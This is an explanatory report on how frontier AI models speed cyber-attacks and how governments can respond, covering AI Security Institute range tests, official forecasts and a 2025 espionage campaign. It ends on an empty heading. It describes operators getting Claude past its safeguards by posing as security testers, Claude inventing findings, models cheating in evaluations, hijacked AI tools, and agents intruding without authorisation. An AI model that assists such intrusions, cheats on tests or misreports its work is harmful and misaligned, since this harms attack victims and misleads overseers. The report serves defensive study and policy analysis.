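# Frontier AI, cyber-attacks and whether governments can respond after the fact

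## Cyber-attacks, frontier AI and what it means for a state to respond

A cyber-attack is an attempt to enter, steal from or disrupt a computer system without the owner's permission. Intelligence services, criminal groups and lone individuals carry them out, and most governments now run an agency that helps defend against them. For decades, the hard parts of an attack required rare skills, and the shortage of people who had them limited the number and speed of serious attacks.

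Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are easing that shortage. A frontier model can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and keep up a long intrusion with little human help. In April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that such models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack on it from months to hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) titled its December warning *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

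Governments have mostly dealt with cyber-attacks after the fact, helping victims who call once something has broken. It is unclear whether this approach can cope with attacks that take hours, or with dangers that begin inside an AI company before any attack. It is also unclear how much would have to be in place beforehand.

### The course of an attack

Security specialists call the steps of an attack a kill chain. Published versions differ in the number of steps, but four are enough to understand what AI has changed: reconnaissance, first entry, spread to other machines, and theft or damage.

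Reconnaissance means learning which of a target's servers can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and the names and email addresses of the target's staff. It used to take analysts who could recognise a product from small clues and were patient enough to do so hundreds of times. An AI agent can now do this in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models, describes Russian spies who had AI identify their targets' email and remote-access systems and build target lists for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or plant malicious code.

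Attackers first get in by exploiting a software flaw or deceiving a person. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, says that attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of the 2025 intrusions Mandiant investigated and through deceptive phone calls in 11%. Writing code to exploit a flaw used to be the scarcest skill in hacking. It required reverse engineers, who can examine a finished program and work out how it operates internally, and it often took them weeks. Agents can now do some of this work in hours, and they also build and run phishing sites.

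Intruders seldom land first on the machine they want, so they have to find stored passwords, gain administrator rights and log in to other machines on an unfamiliar network. This step, called lateral movement, requires judgement during the attack, and attackers were slow to use AI for it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught. In one of the later intrusions that Anthropic describes, the attacker went from a single stolen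 developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The attackers then do what they broke in to do. Spies copy mailboxes, while extortionists copy customer records or encrypt the victim's files and, increasingly, destroy the backups too. Large thefts used to require a lot of labour because someone had to read the stolen data. The Russian group had AI extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes. Across the cases in Anthropic's report, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

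Doing all four steps in a row is harder than doing any one of them, because an early mistake can spoil the later steps. In June 2026 *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of trials in cyber ranges (simulated networks on which whole attacks can safely run), concluded that frontier systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". But by 1 December two models had solved the hardest range that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

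A model's performance in tests does not show how attackers have used it. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. This assessment comes from a firm that sees a great many breaches, but it covers 2025 and is only weak evidence of what attackers can do with the models of late 2026.

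### One flaw, and the trouble with fixing it

A hypothetical hospital stores its X-rays on a server running a small supplier's program. Every image file begins with a number giving the file's length, and the program uses that number without checking it. Anyone who sends a file with a false number can make the program write data past the memory set aside for the image, into memory that controls what the program does next.

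This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It is called a zero-day while the supplier does not know about it and so has no fix. A file crafted so that the stray data runs the attacker's own commands is an exploit. The supplier's fix, called a patch, may be a single added line that compares the stated length with the real one.

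Suppose the supplier publishes the patch. An attacker who had never heard of the flaw can download the old and new versions, compare them, and find the added line, which shows where the program was weak and what sort of file to send. Specialists call this patch diffing. Keeping the source code secret slows the comparison but does not prevent it, because the attacker can compare the finished programs instead. Hospitals that have not installed the patch remain vulnerable to a flaw that is now public.

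Defenders used to be able to count on attackers taking a while to develop an exploit by comparing software before and after a fix. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and of 25 flaws that Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that delay is left. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave the company's Claude Mythos Preview model 18 past security fixes for the Firefox browser, along with the program before and after each fix, but no internet access. It produced eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Fixes had been in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users got the release that contained them. On 21 Windows flaws, without source code, the model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary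 user complete control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. Windows' managed update service typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet of computers, and forces a restart only on day 11.

The model's developer ran these tests, and the Firefox exploits worked against one component of the browser, without the full program's protections. Real attackers also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But developing an exploit, the step that used to give defenders the most time, now takes very little time.

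Most organisations patch more slowly than Mozilla. The American telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully had risen from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reported. They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. AI-assisted flaw-hunting did not cause this decline, because the data predate it, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The backlog will probably grow. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, the NCSC has told organisations to get ready for a wave of patches because skilled people with AI can now get at decades of neglected software problems. Attackers can also diff each of those patches to find the flaw it fixes.

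Patching is harder for hospitals than for most organisations, and for good reasons. A faulty update to a medical device can hurt a patient, so ECRI's *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020) advises against patching one without specific guidance from its manufacturer. A security executive told the trade magazine 24x7 that some machines cannot be out of service for days or weeks while patients depend on them. Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three device makers for *Patching Up* (2025), and doubted that conventional patching can work in the sector "without overwhelming it operationally and financially".

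Faster patching would not prevent every attack. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploitation in 2025 was minus seven days, so attackers were routinely exploiting vulnerabilities before a patch existed.

### How a state responds

The standard American guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses a definition of an incident from federal law, which broadly covers an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that breaks or threatens to break security rules. The guidance is for organisations of every kind. When a state becomes involved, the response usually has six stages, which the hospital can illustrate.

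Its technicians notice the image server sending out data at night (detection). They tell the national cyber agency and, because patient records are involved, whichever regulator the law names (reporting). The agency assesses how serious the incident is and whether other hospitals run the same program (triage). The hospital cuts the server off from the network and blocks the stolen accounts (containment), then rebuilds from clean backups (recovery). Somebody also tries to establish who did it (attribution), which can continue long after the server is running again.

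Several public bodies share this work. The cyber agency supplies technical help and warns others who may be exposed. Regulators enforce legal duties, police collect evidence for a prosecution, and intelligence services can trace foreign operators using sources that hospitals lack. The boundaries vary by country. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, describes itself in its *Annual Review 2022* (2022) as part of GCHQ, an intelligence service that intercepts communications. NCSC assessments, such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge and open sources. The hospital and its contractors, rather than any of these public bodies, normally repair the server, and the hospital's managers decide whether to switch off a system on which patients depend.

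The arrangement assumes a human attacker. Most of a state's options after attribution, such as arrest, sanctions or a public accusation, work on people and governments. In all of NIST's examples of incidents, "an attacker" does something. The legal definition is broader and would cover an intrusion that no person had ordered, but it does not settle whom the police should question in that case.

Responding after the fact also depends on the victim noticing the attack. In Mandiant's 2025 data, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. The overall median has fallen from 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek, but in 34% of the 2025 cases the victim still learned of the breach from an outsider. Official statistics also miss undetected breaches. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* counts only the breaches that organisations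 identified and were willing to report.

A response also needs time for telephone calls, meetings and finding the right engineer, sometimes on a Sunday. Criminals had been shortening that time without much help from AI. The gang that breaks in often passes its access to another gang, which does the damage. The median interval between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher, mostly because the first gang now installs the second gang's tools in advance. AI shortens the time further by speeding up the stages that still depended on scarce experts. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery, which once took a day or two, now often takes weeks or months.

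### Three situations

"AI cyber threat" can refer to three situations that leave a government with different things to respond to.

People may use AI to carry out cyber-attacks. This is closest to what the existing system was built for, because there is a culprit and a victim. The difference is that the company whose model the attackers used may see the attack in its records before the victim does, so a government may depend on that company for its first warning.

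A new model may make attacks easier for whoever gets hold of it. At this stage no attack has happened, so there is no victim to report one. The evidence consists of test results, and at first the developer may be the only one who has them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of the leading AI companies, finds that the thresholds in these companies' safety policies converge on two: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that can complete an attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign. But the companies have not agreed on what "significantly" means, so each developer must judge when it has something to tell a government.

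An AI agent given a legitimate task may also enter a system that nobody told or authorised it to enter. There is a victim, as in an ordinary attack, but perhaps no person who meant any harm. Methods that start from an adversary's intent handle this badly. Guru and colleagues met a related difficulty when they designed their risk score. The usual formula multiplies threat by vulnerability by impact, so an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a self-spreading exploit would score zero because they had no malicious intent. To avoid this, they added the factors instead.

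### The response timeline

Later sections compare the cases by five dates, which together make up a response timeline. What counts as each date depends on the situation.

| Date | People attack with AI | A new model makes attacks easier | An agent intrudes without being told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| It begins | The attackers take their first step against a target | The model first has the capability | The agent first enters a system without permission |
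| The developer or victim finds out | The victim sees the intrusion, or the developer sees the misuse | Tests reveal the capability | The developer or the system's owner notices |
| A government learns of it | Either of them reports it | The developer shares its results, or officials run their own tests | Either of them reports it |
| The government acts | It warns, assists, investigates or imposes sanctions | It warns, tests further or restricts access | It assists, investigates or gives the developer orders |
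| Protection is in place | The intruder is out and the machines have their patches | Defenders have fixed what the model can find, or limits on access hold | The agent has stopped and its way in no longer works |

The fifth date is the easiest to get wrong, because people can mistake a published patch for an installed one. Suppose the intruder enters the invented hospital on 1 March. The staff notice on 15 March, after Mandiant's median of 14 days. They report it on the 17th, and the government's cyber agency takes only one day to warn every other hospital. The supplier publishes a patch on 25 March. If the other hospitals take Verizon's median of 43 days to install it, a typical one is safe on 7 May, 67 days after the break-in.

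## Official threat warnings and the first attacks run largely by AI

Governments can shorten such delays if they know what kind of attack to expect, and several have published forecasts. Britain's are the easiest to check because the NCSC gives its probability words fixed meanings, using a scale shared by British intelligence analysts. "Almost certain" means a chance of at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, a "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, "unlikely" 25–35%, and a "remote chance" 5% or less.

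### British forecasts of 2024 and 2025

On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment of the next two years. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number of attacks and the harm they did, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. How much AI helped would depend on the attacker's skill and the stage of the attack, and the NCSC graded this on a four-step scale: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

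| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
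| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The ranking has proved fairly accurate. Lateral movement was still a rare use of AI among the accounts Anthropic banned up to March 2026. The NCSC also expected sophisticated uses to remain limited to attackers who had expertise, money and good training data, and thought the more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. It assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI", and warned that one could change the outlook for zero-days. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that built browser exploits within hours, appeared in April 2026, about three months after the forecast period ended.

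On 7 May 2025 the NCSC issued a second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC now expected the biggest change to come from AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already fallen to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. There was only a remote chance that every defender would have AI by 2027, so a large proportion of systems would almost certainly fall behind those that kept pace. If defences failed to improve, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers.

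In the best-known judgement of its 2025 assessment, the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled attackers would have to remain involved. It added that "technical surprise is likely".

The forecast about time has come true, at least in tests of how fast a model can turn a patch into an exploit. The forecast about automation is harder to judge. Four months after the NCSC made it, a group used AI to do most of the work in an espionage campaign, but people kept the main decisions, much as the agency expected. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from four companies got into real systems during security tests. These intrusions were automated but hardly advanced, since the agents mostly used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Events that the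 NCSC rates "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten, so an organisation that took the word as a reason not to plan for such attacks misread it.

### The warnings of 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued guidance on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In an update three weeks later, ASD (2026) warned that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would be many months behind the frontier. By then, researchers had used cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reproduce many of the techniques Mythos used to find flaws.

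This was good evidence that AI could find flaws, but weaker evidence that it could carry out whole attacks. Mythos had completed a 32-step simulated intrusion in some runs, but ASD itself noted that it often got stuck in more complex networks and needed further guidance from people. The agency thought the main danger was faster discovery and exploitation of flaws, and did not think AI had introduced new tactics. It also expected costs to fall until even individual attackers could afford a capable system, though it gave no date.

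On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, issued a joint statement. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They gave no probability and did not define the transformation, so nobody can score the statement the way they can score the NCSC's forecasts. The agencies also said that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months, a narrower claim that is easier to check, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*.

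The agencies recommended exposing fewer systems, patching faster, replacing unsupported equipment, controlling access and rehearsing for a breach. Cybersecurity Dive observed that experts had been recommending the same measures for decades.

Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably by 22 September, Martin reported. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

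Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors were reporting intrusions by people using agent software built for authorised security testing. The two statements are compatible, because attackers may have started using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. AI-assisted attacks could then rise sharply while the total rose much less.

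In its annual review in November, the NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028. It considered it highly likely that by then someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, locking the victim's files and demanding payment. It also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The attacks the review recorded in the year to 31 August 2026 were much more ordinary, and most of the successful ones relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or deception.

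The NCSC's Peter Haigh had a more specific basis for his December post on a "major step change". On the same day, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company with sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in earlier ranges, had not deliberately left a way in.

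OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. ASD's expectation about cost has therefore come true for model usage, although an attacker would also need a model without working safeguards.

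AISI had switched those safeguards off. Its range had no security staff watching, no cloud systems and no real users, and a misconfiguration gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC therefore said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But KBY Technologies reported that the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards.

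In the post, the NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable capability, probably during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the frontier by four to six months. Counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, that lag would put the date between March and May. Until then, the agency wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, though patching typically takes weeks. It also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. That would include its own assessment of May 2025, and it has since issued a newer one that looks ahead to 2028.

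### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company expressed "high confidence" in this attribution. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed intrusions at only a handful of them.

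Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, from reconnaissance to organising the stolen data. The operators got it to cooperate by pretending to be doing legitimate security testing. They chose the targets themselves and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in a campaign. They decided, for example, whether to move from studying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the network, and which data to take.

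The percentage measures the amount of work and gives little indication of who was in charge. Claude also made mistakes that a human team would have had to catch. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent about ten days working out how far it extended. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

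| Date | The 2025 espionage campaign |
|---|---|
| It begins | Anthropic has given no date |
| The developer or victim finds out | Mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detects the misuse |
| A government learns of it | During the investigation of about ten days that followed; no exact date is public |
| The government acts | Anthropic's account gives no date or action |
| Protection is in place | Anthropic banned the accounts during the investigation; no date is public for the removal of intruders from victims' networks |

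Anthropic, a foreign company, could see many of the intrusions at once because the attackers were running them on its service. It told victims and officials, so the third date came quickly. But this depended on Anthropic looking for misuse and choosing to report what it found, and other organisations did not get a public account until 13 November.

Outside specialists could check little of that account. Anthropic named no victims and did not publish the usual technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other defenders could have used to search for the same intruders. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who criticised the omission. Others doubted that attackers could get so much reliable work from a model that often failed ordinary users. Anthropic had the best view of the evidence, but it also had a commercial interest in the story because it sells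 AI for cyber defence.

Later evidence partly answers this criticism and makes the 2025 account more plausible. AISI's tests leave little doubt that a model can now carry out most of an intrusion by itself, and the NCSC has received reports from victims whose attackers used agents. But Anthropic is still the only source for the 80–90% figure and the attribution to China.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation, as The Record reported in November. The FBI had also blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

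Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews, according to Futurism. The attackers also hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the only novelty was that the victim had an AI tool to hijack, since the other steps needed no AI. Segal therefore disagreed that the theft was a landmark in AI-driven crime, as the hijacking had made it seem.

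The Bybit theft supports Segal's view, because the same operation had already stolen on a huge scale. On this account the Binance theft, unlike the 2025 campaign, was not largely run by AI. It fits a different forecast from May 2025, when the NCSC said that the spread of AI through British organisations almost certainly gave attackers more to attack, and that they could already exploit AI systems to reach other systems connected to them.

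Limits on who may use frontier models could have hampered the spies of 2025, who needed Claude to do their work, but would have done little for Binance, which needed tighter control over what its own tool could access and what it could do without a person's approval.

### What changes for states

More people can now carry out competent cyber-attacks. The NCSC attributes the rise since September largely to freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one such framework, Artex, which was reportedly behind an October intrusion at the European Commission. These tools exploit familiar kinds of weakness, but they search exhaustively, cost little, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The next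 step, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra that anyone can download, is still a forecast.

Agents also let one group attack many targets at once, as in the 2025 campaign. National agencies cannot expand as easily. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases (six to seven a week) and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin. If a single campaign broke into 30 British organisations and all of them needed help, it would add more than a month's work at once. Horne's "unprecedented rise" is also a forecast, but it would strain this system even if each attack were ordinary.

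Britain has begun to build defensive capacity in advance. In Project DROMOS, the government used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. A planned four-week pilot grew into work on live systems that found hundreds of potential problems. The NCSC plans a £70 million centre to search for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the wider economy. Martin reported that another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents.

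In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI would favour attackers in the short term, because defenders cannot yet let it act as freely on their own systems. The NCSC's annual review puts the long-run advantage with defenders, who control their networks and can watch and change them. Both can be right, but the defenders' long-run advantage depends on investment that many organisations have not made.

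The time available to respond is also shrinking. Real intruders have already matched the pace of the fastest Zero Energy run, as in the three-hour cloud takeover that Anthropic described. Attacks that use today's frameworks are easy to detect, but Martin reported that the NCSC warned in November that future versions might be stealthier. Detection is also of little use if nobody on duty has the authority to disconnect a system.

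Of these changes, harder attribution has the least evidence behind it. Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, and the FBI named a culprit for the Binance theft within weeks. Attribution could still become harder because investigators rely partly on an attacker's tools and habits, which are less useful as evidence when spies and criminals run the same framework. In 2025 investigators also had Anthropic's records of what the attackers had asked Claude to do. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no such records with any company, and no company is in a position to warn the victims.

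## Claude Mythos Preview: what the tests measured

The spies who used Claude in 2025 had to catch its mistakes themselves. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, seemed to need much less supervision. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, called it "extremely autonomous", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability and let only selected organisations use it, mainly to find and repair flaws in their own software.

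No attack using Mythos had come to light, so governments had to judge the danger from test results, many of which came from the company that had built the model. Britain was better placed than most countries because AISI, a government body, had run its own tests.

### The British tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability in two ways. The simpler is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI has 95 short tasks of this general kind at four levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

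That number is imprecise because AISI averaged only five runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI later compared the two models on expert tasks and gave Mythos Preview 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%. The gap between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the gap between the two models in that comparison.

Each of these tasks also tests only one skill. To see whether a model could combine skills, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

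Small gains in reliability make a large difference over a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model that completed each step 96.3% of the time would finish about 3 runs in 10, while one that completed each step 98.4% of the time would finish about 6 in 10. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, but the same effect can make a model look mediocre on a range one month and dangerous soon afterwards.

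Trying again uses computing power, which AISI measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Every command, screen of output and line of the model's reasoning uses some of them. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. A larger allowance lets a model that has spent an hour on a useless password back out and try another machine, when it would otherwise have to stop. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. The test therefore gives a minimum for what the model could do, and an attacker with more money could have bought more attempts.

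In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

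With only ten attempts, the result on The Last Ones is weak evidence on its own that the newer version was better. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three runs or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The success on Cooling Tower makes the improvement more convincing.

Anthropic had given the newer version to its selected partners on 7 April, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI's first report therefore described a weaker model than the one those partners already had.

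### What the ranges left out

Both ranges were easier to attack than a real company's network. AISI started the model inside the network, so it did not have to get past the outer defences. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the usual defensive software was missing. The model therefore faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts, which might get an intruder locked out of a real network within minutes.

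AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. A government cannot use the results to estimate how many of its hospitals or ministries such a model could compromise, because that depends on how quickly their staff would notice an attack and react.

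The tests also do not show that defended networks were safe. A model with no reason to avoid detection will probably be noisy, so noise in such a test is poor evidence of how it would behave if told to be quiet. Many real organisations resemble the range, with nobody on duty at night and alerts that go unread.

AISI had known about this weakness since at least February 2025, when one of its researchers listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limits of capture-the-flag tests and described plans for ranges with defensive tools (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Fourteen months later, the ranges AISI used for Mythos still had no active defence, and developers release new models faster than testers can build realistic defended networks.

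Models can also cheat. In July the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*. When a model completes a run, someone therefore needs to check how it did so.

### Tests with someone defending

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), from the same month as the Mythos announcement, fills part of the gap by using AI agents as both attackers and defenders. The attacking agents succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases against undefended networks. A defending agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines in a simulated military intelligence network. It did worse in a simulated company, but the attacker still took three times as long to break in and captured 45% fewer machines than with no defender.

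A much smaller model, which an organisation could run on its own computers, detected the company intruder in about 20 minutes, a tenth of the time Opus 4.6 needed. Monitoring mattered most in these trials. Every successful move to another machine relied on stolen or exposed credentials, and the defending agents made some of the same mistakes as human security teams. These trials did not test Mythos, and an agent that can hold off one generation of attackers may fail against the next.

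Other trials used defensive software without an active defender. In *AgentCyberRange*, models rewrote their attack code to get past the protection on individual machines, and found real flaws that the researchers had not included in the test. The AI Security Institute had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live one, and reports that every model found something worth fixing.

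The most useful evidence on stealth comes from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports nearly equal scores for avoiding detection, 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. Tests without monitoring therefore measure the skills that have improved fastest and leave out one that has barely improved. The risk to defenders who monitor their networks may have grown less than the range results imply.

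None of these trials tested a Mythos-class model against a staffed security team on a live company network, which is what most worries governments.

### A real jump, but in what?

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the two claims had to be judged separately.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and fitted a trend line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The interval for Mythos is wide, so seven months is a rough figure, but even three months would be a real jump.

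The model's ability to find flaws was harder to judge because no good benchmark existed. Epoch instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise does not prove that the model was better at finding flaws than older ones. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the repair effort, and a sudden increase in searching would have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

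Several sceptics made a version of this argument. Axios noted on the day of the announcement that Opus 4.6 had already found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding a new one, but AISLE's result suggests that many cheap models searching in parallel could do some of the same work.

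The best test case was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because others had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and called it a major advance. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code. But giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW also found Mythos weaker at judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. Some critics dismissed the limits on access as publicity.

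Epoch replied that the sceptics were partly right about Mythos's ability to find flaws but mostly wrong about its ability to exploit them. Some comparisons that put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos had used the early version. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, so no difference could appear. Simply counting the flaws found also misses one advantage of Mythos. It could check whether a suspected flaw was real by writing a working exploit, which saved engineers from investigating false alarms. The curl maintainers also remarked on how few false alarms there were.

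More than 100 security specialists later objected to a federal order that restricted subsequent models in Anthropic's Mythos family. They told the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is a reasonable argument against singling out one company, but it is no reason for governments to worry less, because a capability is harder to contain when several companies have it.

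### "Not in weeks but in hours"

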